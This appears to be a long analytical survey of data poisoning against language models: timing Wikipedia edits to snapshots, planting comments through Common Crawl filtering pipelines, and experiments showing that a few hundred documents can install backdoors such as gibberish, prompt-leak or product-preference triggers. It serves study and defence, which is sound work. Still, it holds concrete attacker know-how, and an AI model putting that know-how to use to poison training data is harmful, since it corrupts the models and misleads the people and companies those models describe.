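Language models are often trained on Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 model, and it makes up a larger share of the data for many other languages than for English. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers and automated tools undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so a false sentence seems unlikely to end up in a training set.

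Developers normally train on snapshots that Wikipedia offers, rather than on the live site, which it forbids crawling in bulk. Snapshots are files that contain the text of every article at the time of copying. If a false sentence is in an article when the copying program reaches it, the sentence stays in the snapshot after editors have removed it from the site, and everyone who trains on that snapshot gets it.

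In 2022 the English Wikipedia produced snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying took nearly a day, so two articles in the same snapshot could be copied hours apart. The copying programs worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published their progress. This helped people who rely on the files, but it also let outsiders estimate when the programs would copy a given article. Most of the team's estimates were correct to within about half an hour.

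They never tested this by editing an article, because they thought that would be unethical. They calculated the chance of success from past edits instead. An edit gets into the snapshot if the program hasn't copied the article yet and if nobody undoes the edit before it does:

P(edit is kept) = P(article not yet copied) × P(edit not undone before copying)

The earlier an edit is made, the less likely it is to miss the copying program, but the more time editors have to notice it. To estimate how fast editors react, the team went through 18 months of English Wikipedia edits and picked out those whose comments showed that they undid an earlier edit. About 32% of these came more than an hour after the edit they reversed.

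The team didn't know the exact copying times, so they made two assumptions that were unfavourable to the attacker. They treated an edit as too late if the program might already have copied the article, and they gave editors the longest plausible time to undo it. With the best choice of timing, the chance of success averaged 6.5% across all articles.

The paper says an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. The figure makes more sense as the odds that a single edit to a single article would succeed, about one in 15, because Wikipedia would limit or ban an account that tried to edit hundreds of thousands of articles in a day, as the paper acknowledges. The odds would be higher for someone who kept trying, and lower if Wikipedia's other safeguards intervened.

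The calculation also treats all articles and edits alike. The edits in the sample had all been noticed and undone, and many were presumably crude vandalism. A plausible false sentence in an article that few people read might last for months. It would then be in every snapshot taken in that time, and the attacker would not need to time the edit.

In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted 467 million undone edits across all of Wikimedia's sites. About 55% lasted less than 48 hours, but 13% lasted more than a year. In 35% of cases the edit was undone in a later calendar month than it was made, so a snapshot taken on the first of the month would probably have included it. These figures are a poor guide to vandalism on the English Wikipedia, because they cover every kind of reversal, including routine corrections by bots, and the sites with the longest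 delays were all editions of Wiktionary, Wikimedia's dictionary.

The team repeated the calculation for 35 other-language Wikipedias and found 22 easier to poison than the English one. The median odds were 8.2% and the highest were 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their copying times are easier to predict.

### Timing defences and Wikimedia's new exports

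Hashes wouldn't help here, because the false sentence is already in the official copy. Carlini and colleagues proposed giving editors more time by having Wikipedia copy articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker would then have to keep a false edit in place for the whole run to be sure of success. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the copying were spread over 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit at an arbitrary moment, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring it from new accounts.

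Their other proposal was to hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Only corrections from trusted editors would be applied, since otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete true statements. Editors undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the files as waiting five minutes. Neither proposal does much about false text that editors don't recognise as false.

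Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since rebuilt much of its export system, though apparently for other reasons. In earlier planning notes, Wikimedia described the project as a way to modernise the process and reduce maintenance. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) adds the goal of switching off the old text export system.

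In January 2026, Wikimedia (2026) decided to publish the new exports alongside the old ones and to drop the mid-month snapshots. In *SQL metadata files problem*, a bot operator, The Anome, complained about missing files, and a reply confirmed that files previously released on the 1st and the 20th now came out only on the 1st. This halves the number of snapshots an attacker could target, but the remaining one still comes out on a fixed date.

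According to Wikimedia, the new exports come from a stored table of page versions, and a separate job periodically checks for versions missing from the table. The copying times that the team measured in 2022 probably don't apply to these exports. However, the old system still exists, and in the discussion of the January decision, Wikimedia staff said they had no plans to remove its file of current articles, which several users said their tools depended on. The announced changes don't include a random order or a waiting period for corrections.

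The new files do have cryptographic hashes, as Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records. These let a user check that a file hasn't changed since Wikimedia produced it. The check would reveal tampering with a copy on another server, but not a false sentence that was already in the article at export.

Large AI companies may not use the public snapshots at all. Wikimedia also supplies regularly updated copies of articles through a commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, and most major AI developers had signed up by January 2026. The 2022 estimate does not cover how likely a short-lived edit is to reach them through that service.

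### Common Crawl

The first version of the paper had an appendix on Common Crawl, the archive behind most of Olmo 3's training text. Unlike an image index, Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys a lapsed domain today can't change last year's archive. But if the crawler returns to the site, it will collect whatever the new owner has put there, and that text will stay in the new archive permanently. Common Crawl has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors, who might remove the text first. The team didn't try this attack.

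They also pointed out that filtering can increase the share of planted text in a dataset. A megabyte of planted text would be about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl archive. CC-100 is a much smaller collection that its makers filtered from Common Crawl and sorted by language. If the same megabyte survived that filtering, it would make up 0.0012% of the English part, or 9.1% of the part for Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. A company whose customers mostly use a language with little text online may therefore be more exposed than its size suggests.

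The defences for image lists and Wikipedia are hard to apply to ordinary web pages, which have no approved original to compare with. Legitimate pages also change all the time, sometimes completely. Carlini and colleagues suggested that users might trust only material that appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on many sites. That could work for well-known facts, but like TrustRank it would exclude much of what honest people write about small firms.

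### Choosing a target by name

Both attacks let the attacker choose a target. The team found the 1,000 images for the CLIP test by searching captions for particular words, and a company's name is as easy to search for as "apple". However, they used labels with at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains. Finding that many is feasible for everyday objects in a dataset of 408 million pictures, but would be much harder for most companies.

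If one caption in every 100,000 mentioned Marrowby, an unusually high rate for a single workshop, LAION-400M would contain about 4,080 pictures of its bikes. At the dataset's average rate of 0.71%, about 29 would be on lapsed domains, and not all of those domains would be for sale. The paper's test needed 1,000 images. Fewer might be enough for a name with so little competing material, but the paper didn't test that.

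The three face datasets label every picture with a person's name, so people are easier to single out in them than companies. These datasets also had the largest shares of expired domains. But they are small and old, and researchers built them to train face recognition systems, not chatbots.

An attacker can find a company's Wikipedia article, if it has one, by looking up the company's name instead of searching through image captions. How quickly someone removes a false claim depends on who is watching the article. A large company's article probably has many regular readers and editors, while a small firm's may have none, and "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" predicts that attackers would prefer less active articles. Even when an edit gets into a snapshot, it alters one document among billions. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to create a simple backdoor,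 so there is little reason to expect one altered article to have much effect, unless a developer repeats Wikipedia's text many times in training.

A single edit could do more harm in a database built from Wikipedia, because it could corrupt an answer without any model having to learn from it. The first version of the paper gave the example of DBpedia, which turns Wikipedia's snapshots into facts that a program can look up. If someone searched such a database for politicians who had been gang members, one well-timed edit could add an innocent person to the results. The error could last for months because these databases update slowly.

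Nearly all these results concern pictures, which is their main limitation for chatbots. Falcon RefinedWeb is mostly a text corpus, but it appears in the table because it also includes image addresses. Developers usually share text as stored copies, since text takes up much less space than pictures, and a stored copy doesn't change when a domain changes hands. The $60 figure therefore doesn't apply to the text that language models learn from. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues noted that few studies had yet looked at poisoning text corpora for pretraining. Someone who buys a lapsed domain to reach a language model still needs the crawler to collect the page and the filters to keep it, like anyone else who publishes a page.

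## How planted text passes or fails a training pipeline

Three of the best-documented pipelines for turning crawled pages into training text are those behind Dolma 3 (the corpus used for Olmo 3), Hugging Face's FineWeb, and DataComp-LM (DCLM), a research project on building training sets. All three get their web text mainly or entirely from Common Crawl.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl collects a sample of the web. Nagel (2023), one of the archive's engineers, said in the talk *Common Crawl* that an average monthly crawl contained 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. Crawls have since become smaller, with 2.2 billion pages collected in November 2026. Nagel told Allison (2024), who had asked in *URL seeds?* how the crawler picks its pages, that the number it samples from each registered domain depends on the domain's rank.

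The rank comes from harmonic centrality, which measures how closely links connect a domain to all the others. In Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, the score H of a domain v is:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u)

The sum runs over every other domain u, and d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between u and v. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on. This makes link farms much less useful than they are against PageRank. A thousand new domains that all link to a spammer's site add at most 1,000 to its score. Common Crawl's link graph for June to August 2026 had 119.7 million domains, and a site four links away from a third of them would score about 10 million. A single link from such a site would raise the spammer's score far more than the link farm would, and TrustRank had the same weakness.

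In 2022 the crawler could take up to 35 million addresses from each of the top domains and up to 1,000 from each of the lowest-ranked, which would probably cover the whole website of a small firm like Marrowby. Large sites often fall well short of their limit because the crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host and obeys robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site's owner wants crawlers to leave alone. As a result, Common Crawl notes, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. Much of social media is missing altogether. Some publishers also keep comments out, and Nagel gives the example of the German newspaper Die Zeit, which told most crawlers to skip its comment threads.

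Common Crawl tolerates some spam. In October 2017 the crawler ran into a network of spam sites and collected 56 million of their pages, 1.5% of that crawl. Nagel considered spam part of the web and thought "it's ok if some is contained in the data". The engineers started limiting the number of subdomains per domain and blocking the worst clusters, but mainly because crawling them took a lot of resources.

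### From HTML to plain text

Common Crawl saves pages as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. Before training, an extraction program has to separate the main text from menus, buttons and cookie notices. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but it still includes the menus. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared this text with the output of two extraction programs, Resiliparse and Trafilatura. Models trained on either program's output scored three to four points higher on a set of 22 tests. Dolma 3 and DCLM use Resiliparse, and FineWeb uses Trafilatura.

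The program's settings partly determine whether readers' comments survive text extraction. Resiliparse has an option to treat comment sections as main content. Trafilatura includes comments by default, though its manual suggests turning them off to save time. A developer could therefore keep out or let in a good deal of planted text without thinking about security.

The choice of program also affects which pages get through the later filters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied DCLM's filters to each output. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. So a planted comment might reach one developer's corpus and miss another's, even if both use the same filters. Li and colleagues suggest pooling the surviving pages from all three programs,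 which gave them up to 71% more tokens with no loss in test scores. A developer who does this would also keep planted text that got through with only one of the programs.

### Filters for language, form and quality

| Step | Dolma 3 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web source | 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 96 crawls | all crawls before 2023 |
| Extraction program | Resiliparse | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
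| Rules about form | length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases | repetition, short lines, missing punctuation | rules from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb |
| Duplicates | removed across all crawls together | removed within each crawl | near-copies removed |
| Quality classifier | drops the worst and repeats the best, by topic | none | keeps the top 10% |
| Web tokens in the result | 4.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

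A language classifier estimates how likely a document is to be in English, and FineWeb keeps documents that score at least 0.65. Heuristic filters are simple rules about a text's form. For example, in *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) dropped pages on which very few lines end in punctuation or most lines are very short, as in menus and lists.

Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models and chose the rules that most improved test scores. Such rules also discard good text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes another open corpus, found that heuristic filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that a separate classifier had rated as high quality. If developers loosen the filters to recover that text, they will probably keep more planted text as well.

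A quality classifier scores each document by its resemblance to examples of good text. DCLM's classifier is a small program that bases its score on words and pairs of words. Its good examples were answers to instructions and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and its comparison examples were ordinary web text. A clear explanation should therefore score well even if it is wrong.

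The DCLM team also tried using PageRank as a quality filter. A model trained on the top 20% of pages by PageRank scored 26.1 on the 22 tests, against 27.5 without a quality filter and 30.2 with the classifier. Link scores helped search engines resist spam, but filtering by PageRank made the model slightly worse, so a developer would need a security reason to use it.

A page's subject also affects whether it passes filtering. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value, contains relatively more text about education and history and less about business, finance and law. A page about a company, whether honest or planted, is therefore less likely to get into a corpus like this.

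Dolma 3 compares each document only with others on the same topic, so pages about business don't compete with pages about physics. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best documents up to seven times. A planted comment in one of those documents would be repeated along with the article above it.

### Duplicates

A web crawl contains many copies of the same text, and removing them shrank Dolma 3 more than any other step after the heuristic filters. Exact copies made up 67% of the documents at that point, and near-copies made up 23% of the rest.

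FineWeb's method for finding near-copies, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Comparing billions of documents directly would take too long, so the program computes 112 short fingerprints for each one. Any given fingerprint matches between two documents with probability s. The program sorts the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group:

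P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program catches almost all pairs that are 90% similar, about 77% of those that are 75% similar, and only about 5% of those that are 50% similar.

If Marrowby's rival published one false article on 300 sites, a program like this would leave roughly one copy. Repeated comments are harder to catch, because a short comment barely affects how similar two long articles are. When Graf and colleagues added a document-level duplicate filter to their test of planted comments, it did not change how many survived.

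FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can appear in it many times. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all 96 crawls, but this deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, and the text that remained was worse than the text deleted, with more adverts and lists of keywords.

Dolma 3 removes duplicates across all its crawls and keeps the most recent of any near-copies. If a website owner deletes a planted comment and the crawler returns before the developer's cut-off date, the clean page may therefore replace the poisoned one in the corpus.

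### HalfLife: following comments into a corpus

Graf and colleagues used Dolma 3's public tools to estimate how much planted text would get through all these steps. They chose comments because a commenter doesn't need a website or a high rank. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the three probabilities introduced earlier:

P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. To test whether planted text would survive extraction, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words, and extracted the pages' text with Resiliparse. The new text survived in 71.9% of cases. Only 5.5% of the pages then passed Dolma 3's filters.

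| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,446 |
| Page passes heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes English filters | 40.4% | 2,844 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The paper's introduction gives the overall figure as 0.15%, without explaining the difference. The individual steps multiply to 0.134%.

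Most of the losses have little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. This makes sense if the filters' scores depend mostly on the article above the comment. The filters also don't test whether a comment is true, and one claiming that there is no gravity in Australia passed the quality filter with a score nearly 300 times the minimum.

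Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3's pool, and conclude that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia. The comparison probably understates how far comments could reach, because Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents that had already survived filtering, while 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which the filters discard. About 15% of Dolma 3's original documents passed the heuristic and language filters. In the HalfLife test, 0.28% of crawled pages passed the same filters with a planted comment, which would be nearly 2% of the survivors. But the comment figures all assume an attacker who comments on every page that has a comment section, which nobody could do.

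Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. Most attempts would fail at once because the page has no comments. They consider that many attempts feasible with automated posting, although moderators and spam filters would have many chances to notice repeated comments on that scale.

### What the estimate leaves out

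Graf and colleagues did not post comments on live websites, because doing so could have harmed users. They tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common software for pages with comments, with settings that allowed anonymous comments. Their simulation replaced comments that were already public, and so had passed any moderation on the site, but a newly planted comment would still have to pass it.

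In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted them without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03%. But many sites let anyone open an account, so the true figure may lie in between.

The separate count covered 100 of Common Crawl's files. If the December 2025 crawl had 100,000 files, as the August 2026 crawl did, each file held about 21,600 pages, and about 17% of the pages had comments, not 3.4%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure may include pages whose software supports comments but that have none.

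HalfLife also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already collected, whereas an attacker has to comment before the crawler visits and can't be sure which pages it will visit next. Some attempts would fail for this reason alone, but a comment that stays up for a year has several chances to be collected.

Other developers' results could differ a lot, as the 39% overlap between extraction programs suggests. In a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl, 64% of 47 language models had used some filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. But OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, according to Penedo and colleagues. The two companies' unpublished filters may remove comments entirely or keep far more of them than Dolma 3's filters do.

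### Why advertisements don't get in

Anyone with a budget can use automated advertising to put text on thousands of respectable sites without asking their owners, but Common Crawl generally doesn't capture these adverts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. The adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them.

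Some crawlers run scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most advert slots then filled, but 76% of them showed the advert in a separate frame, which the browser seals off from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% put text on the page itself, but none of it came from an advertiser. Two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google shows when it has no advert for a slot, and the rest was stray code.

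If a rival bought adverts attacking Marrowby's brakes, shoppers would see them, but this kind of crawl would not collect them for training. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which Graf and colleagues left out because the publisher decides whether to run them. Such articles often appear as ordinary text, so a crawler could collect them like any other article.

### What rewriting removes

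Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues inserted the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' study into pages that had passed every filter, using more than 250 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish survived along with its trigger in only 1.2% of the documents. In another attack, where a trigger makes the model repeat its instructions, the repetition survived in 1.0%. When the poison was meant to switch off a model's safety training, the harmful answers survived in 70% of the documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, and the backdoor doesn't work without it. Of the claims that one company or product is better than another, 65.3% survived, because a model that is tidying up prose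 treats them as part of the content.

The triggers in this experiment were meaningless strings, which a careful editor would delete as typing errors. Graf and colleagues didn't test company names, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. Rewriting may therefore do less against backdoors triggered by a name than these results suggest, although it could still damage the rest of the planted text.

Rewriting can also bring comments into training. For a short stage after the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of that stage's 100 billion tokens. They used only forums on academic subjects, where claims about a bicycle workshop would be rare. But if a false claim did get through, the model would be trained on it as a multiple-choice question with an answer marked correct.

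### Smaller languages

The three corpora in the table are in English, so a false story in Finnish about a Finnish company would probably not reach them. But developers who want a model to work well in Finnish need Finnish text, and there is much less of it. In 2022, English made up 46.6% of the pages in Common Crawl, Finnish 0.4% and Malayalam, a major language of southern India, 0.02%. As in the CC-100 example, the same planted pages would make up a larger share of a smaller collection. Their share would be about 117 times larger in the Finnish pages than in the English ones, and more than 2,000 times larger in the Malayalam pages.

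Common Crawl's crawler may add to the imbalance. It requests English pages and runs from a data centre in Virginia, so multilingual sites may send it their English version. A company that does most of its business in a smaller language may also have few accurate pages about it in that language to offset a false one.

Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the text available in such languages, but they ran HalfLife only on an English pipeline. A larger share of the text also does not necessarily have a larger effect on the model. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents regardless of corpus size, a small corpus gives the attacker much less of an advantage.

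## How many planted documents it takes to change a model

Experiments since late 2025 suggest that for simple backdoors, the number of planted documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Before then, researchers usually measured poison as a share, which made large models look fairly safe. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share.

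### Poison as a percentage

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 100 million of those tokens (0.1%) were poison. They wrote the planted documents as conversations in the formats of several existing chatbots. None of these matched the format of their own models, because an attacker wouldn't know which format a developer would use. After pretraining, each model went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

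The researchers tested four attacks. The first was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and after post-training it worked on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable. The second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models above a billion parameters, it leaked more text than a hand-written attack on clean models. The third attack made models prefer one product over another, and this preference also survived post-training. The fourth, a backdoor against safety training, did not make the models measurably less safe, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The researchers suspected that the models had trained too little to learn such a complex pattern.

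For the gibberish backdoor, Zhang and colleagues cut the poison rate in steps to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

Since all the models trained on the same amount of text, nobody could tell whether the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned text (0.001%) or the number of poisoned tokens (1 million). For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens rather than 1 million.

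### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

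A poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The aim was again gibberish, partly because researchers can measure it in a pretrained model without any post-training. They used perplexity, which is high when a model considers its own words unlikely:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(i))

Here n is the number of tokens in the output and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

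With 250 documents, the rise at the end of training was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The table sets this against the older assumption of a 0.1% share. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from the charts that Anthropic published.

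| Parameters | Training tokens | Share planted with 250 documents | Documents for a 0.1% share | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 | 400–500 |

The poison's share fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not get weaker. The result fits the earlier study fairly well, since 420,000 tokens is between the 1 million that clearly worked there and the 100,000 that did not.

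The often-quoted threshold of 250 planted documents is only the middle of three numbers that the team tried. In Anthropic's charts, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, and the smallest model after 150 to 250. The true minimum for this backdoor is probably between 100 and 250, and may differ a little from model to model.

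Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a real dilution of the planted documents in the comparison of the four sizes. The extra runs with half and twice the usual text help separate these effects, because they change the amount of clean data without changing the model. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after about the same number of planted documents whether it was training on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is good evidence against dilution, though only over a fourfold range of training data.

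### Other backdoors and more clean data

Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour by resuming the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text was between them.

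They also inserted the poison a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through and almost at the end. In all three cases the backdoor worked well after about four batches made up entirely of poison. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250.

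Part of the difference comes from putting so many poisoned examples in each batch. The team found that a model then needs more of them in total to learn a behaviour, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate updates. But the number of poisoned examples needed may also depend on the behaviour. It can stay constant as the corpus grows and still be much higher for one backdoor than for another.

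Fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range of amounts of clean data. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, mattered more. Lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

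The team fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poison for the same 80% success, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant". The best formula for Pythia did not include dataset size. Souly and colleagues caution against using these formulas to predict what happens in a corpus of trillions of tokens, because others would fit about as well.

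### What clean training does afterwards

The 250-document result applies only to pretrained models, because Souly and colleagues did not turn their gibberish models into chatbots. They did test how long the language-switching backdoor lasted, and found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. Backdoors that all started near 100% success faded at different speeds depending on how the poison was mixed in, but the team had too few runs to explain the pattern.

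A simulated version of safety training worked much better. The team trained the poisoned models to answer in English even when a question was in German. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples were enough to cut it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

That test favoured the defender, because the clean examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write training examples to counter it. Developers train against broad kinds of bad behaviour, such as helping with crimes, but they have no reason to train a model against one invented story about Marrowby's brakes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor survived ordinary post-training that had nothing to do with gibberish.

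### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues think attacks on large models "become easier" as training corpora grow, because attackers have more places to plant text and need hardly any more of it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a 2026 survey of threats from generative AI, notes that the International AI Safety Report cited their result against the idea that larger datasets dilute poison.

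Anthropic described its finding as one about simple, low-stakes backdoors, and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold in larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code. It also argued that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers' main difficulty is getting any text into a corpus. It added that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The experiments don't settle whether one very long document would work as well as many short ones.

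Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, is sceptical, noting that the planted behaviour was gibberish, that the models were far smaller than the leading ones, and that the experiment did not show that 250 documents could install a complex policy. Gibberish is indeed easy to learn, since any random output will do.

The best test so far of a harder behaviour supports this objection. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents to make a 4-billion-parameter agent run an attacker's command when its input contained a rare string. The documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish study. After post-training, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though the team counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

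But the same study also supports the worry that larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones had no extra clean data. At a 0.1% poison rate, success rose steadily from the smallest model to the largest. If that trend continues, a very large model might learn the behaviour from fewer documents than a small one. This is an extrapolation, because their largest model was tiny by current standards.

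Percentages do still matter for a different kind of harm, a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The constants C and a varied with the size of the model and the stage of training. By this formula, a very small share of poisoned data does very little damage to the model as a whole. This should not reassure a company worried about its own name, because a targeted attacker isn't trying to make the model worse at everything else. A model that still performs well is also less likely to arouse suspicion.

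### When the trigger already has a meaning

The triggers in the gibberish and language-switching experiments almost never appeared in clean data, which may explain much of why clean data made so little difference. If a string appears only in planted documents, every document that contains it trains the model towards the same behaviour, and the billions of other pages contain no counterexamples.

A company's name is different. Imagine a very simple model that copies frequencies. If k planted documents follow a name with a false claim and m genuine documents follow it with something else, the model repeats the claim with probability:

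P(false claim) = k / (k + m)

For a secret string, m is zero, so the probability is 1 however large the corpus becomes. If Marrowby has 50 genuine pages, 250 planted ones give a probability of 83%. For a company with 5 million genuine pages, 250 planted ones give a probability of 0.005%. If the number of genuine pages doubles when the corpus doubles, the attacker has to double the planted pages to keep the same probability, so in this simple model the attacker needs a constant percentage of the corpus.

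Planted text probably competes only with text about the same claim, so m should exclude most of what people write about a company. The formula therefore can't show how well known a company must be to be safe.

Direct measurements of this kind of dilution come mostly from text classifiers, much simpler programs that sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. In *BFClass* (2021), researchers planted backdoors on words of varying frequency and recorded how much poison each needed for a success rate above 90%. The minimum rose almost in a straight line:

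E(w) = k × ρ(w) + b

ρ(w) is the share of training documents that contain the word w, and k and b are constants for a given classifier. A word that appears in twice as many documents needs twice as much poison beyond the fixed starting amount b. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a similar pattern in film reviews. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked notably better on "vigorous" than on the more common "strong". But in *BadNL* (2020), almost every word worked nearly 100% of the time, and rare words did only slightly better.

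The closest evidence for pretrained language models comes from Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences between well-known rivals such as Boeing and Airbus. They set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training text and gave larger models proportionally more text, about 40 tokens per parameter. This allows comparisons between models trained on similar amounts of poison but very different amounts of clean text. The shifts in the table are percentage points above a clean model, measured before fine-tuning.

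| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% poison | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| about 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| about 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

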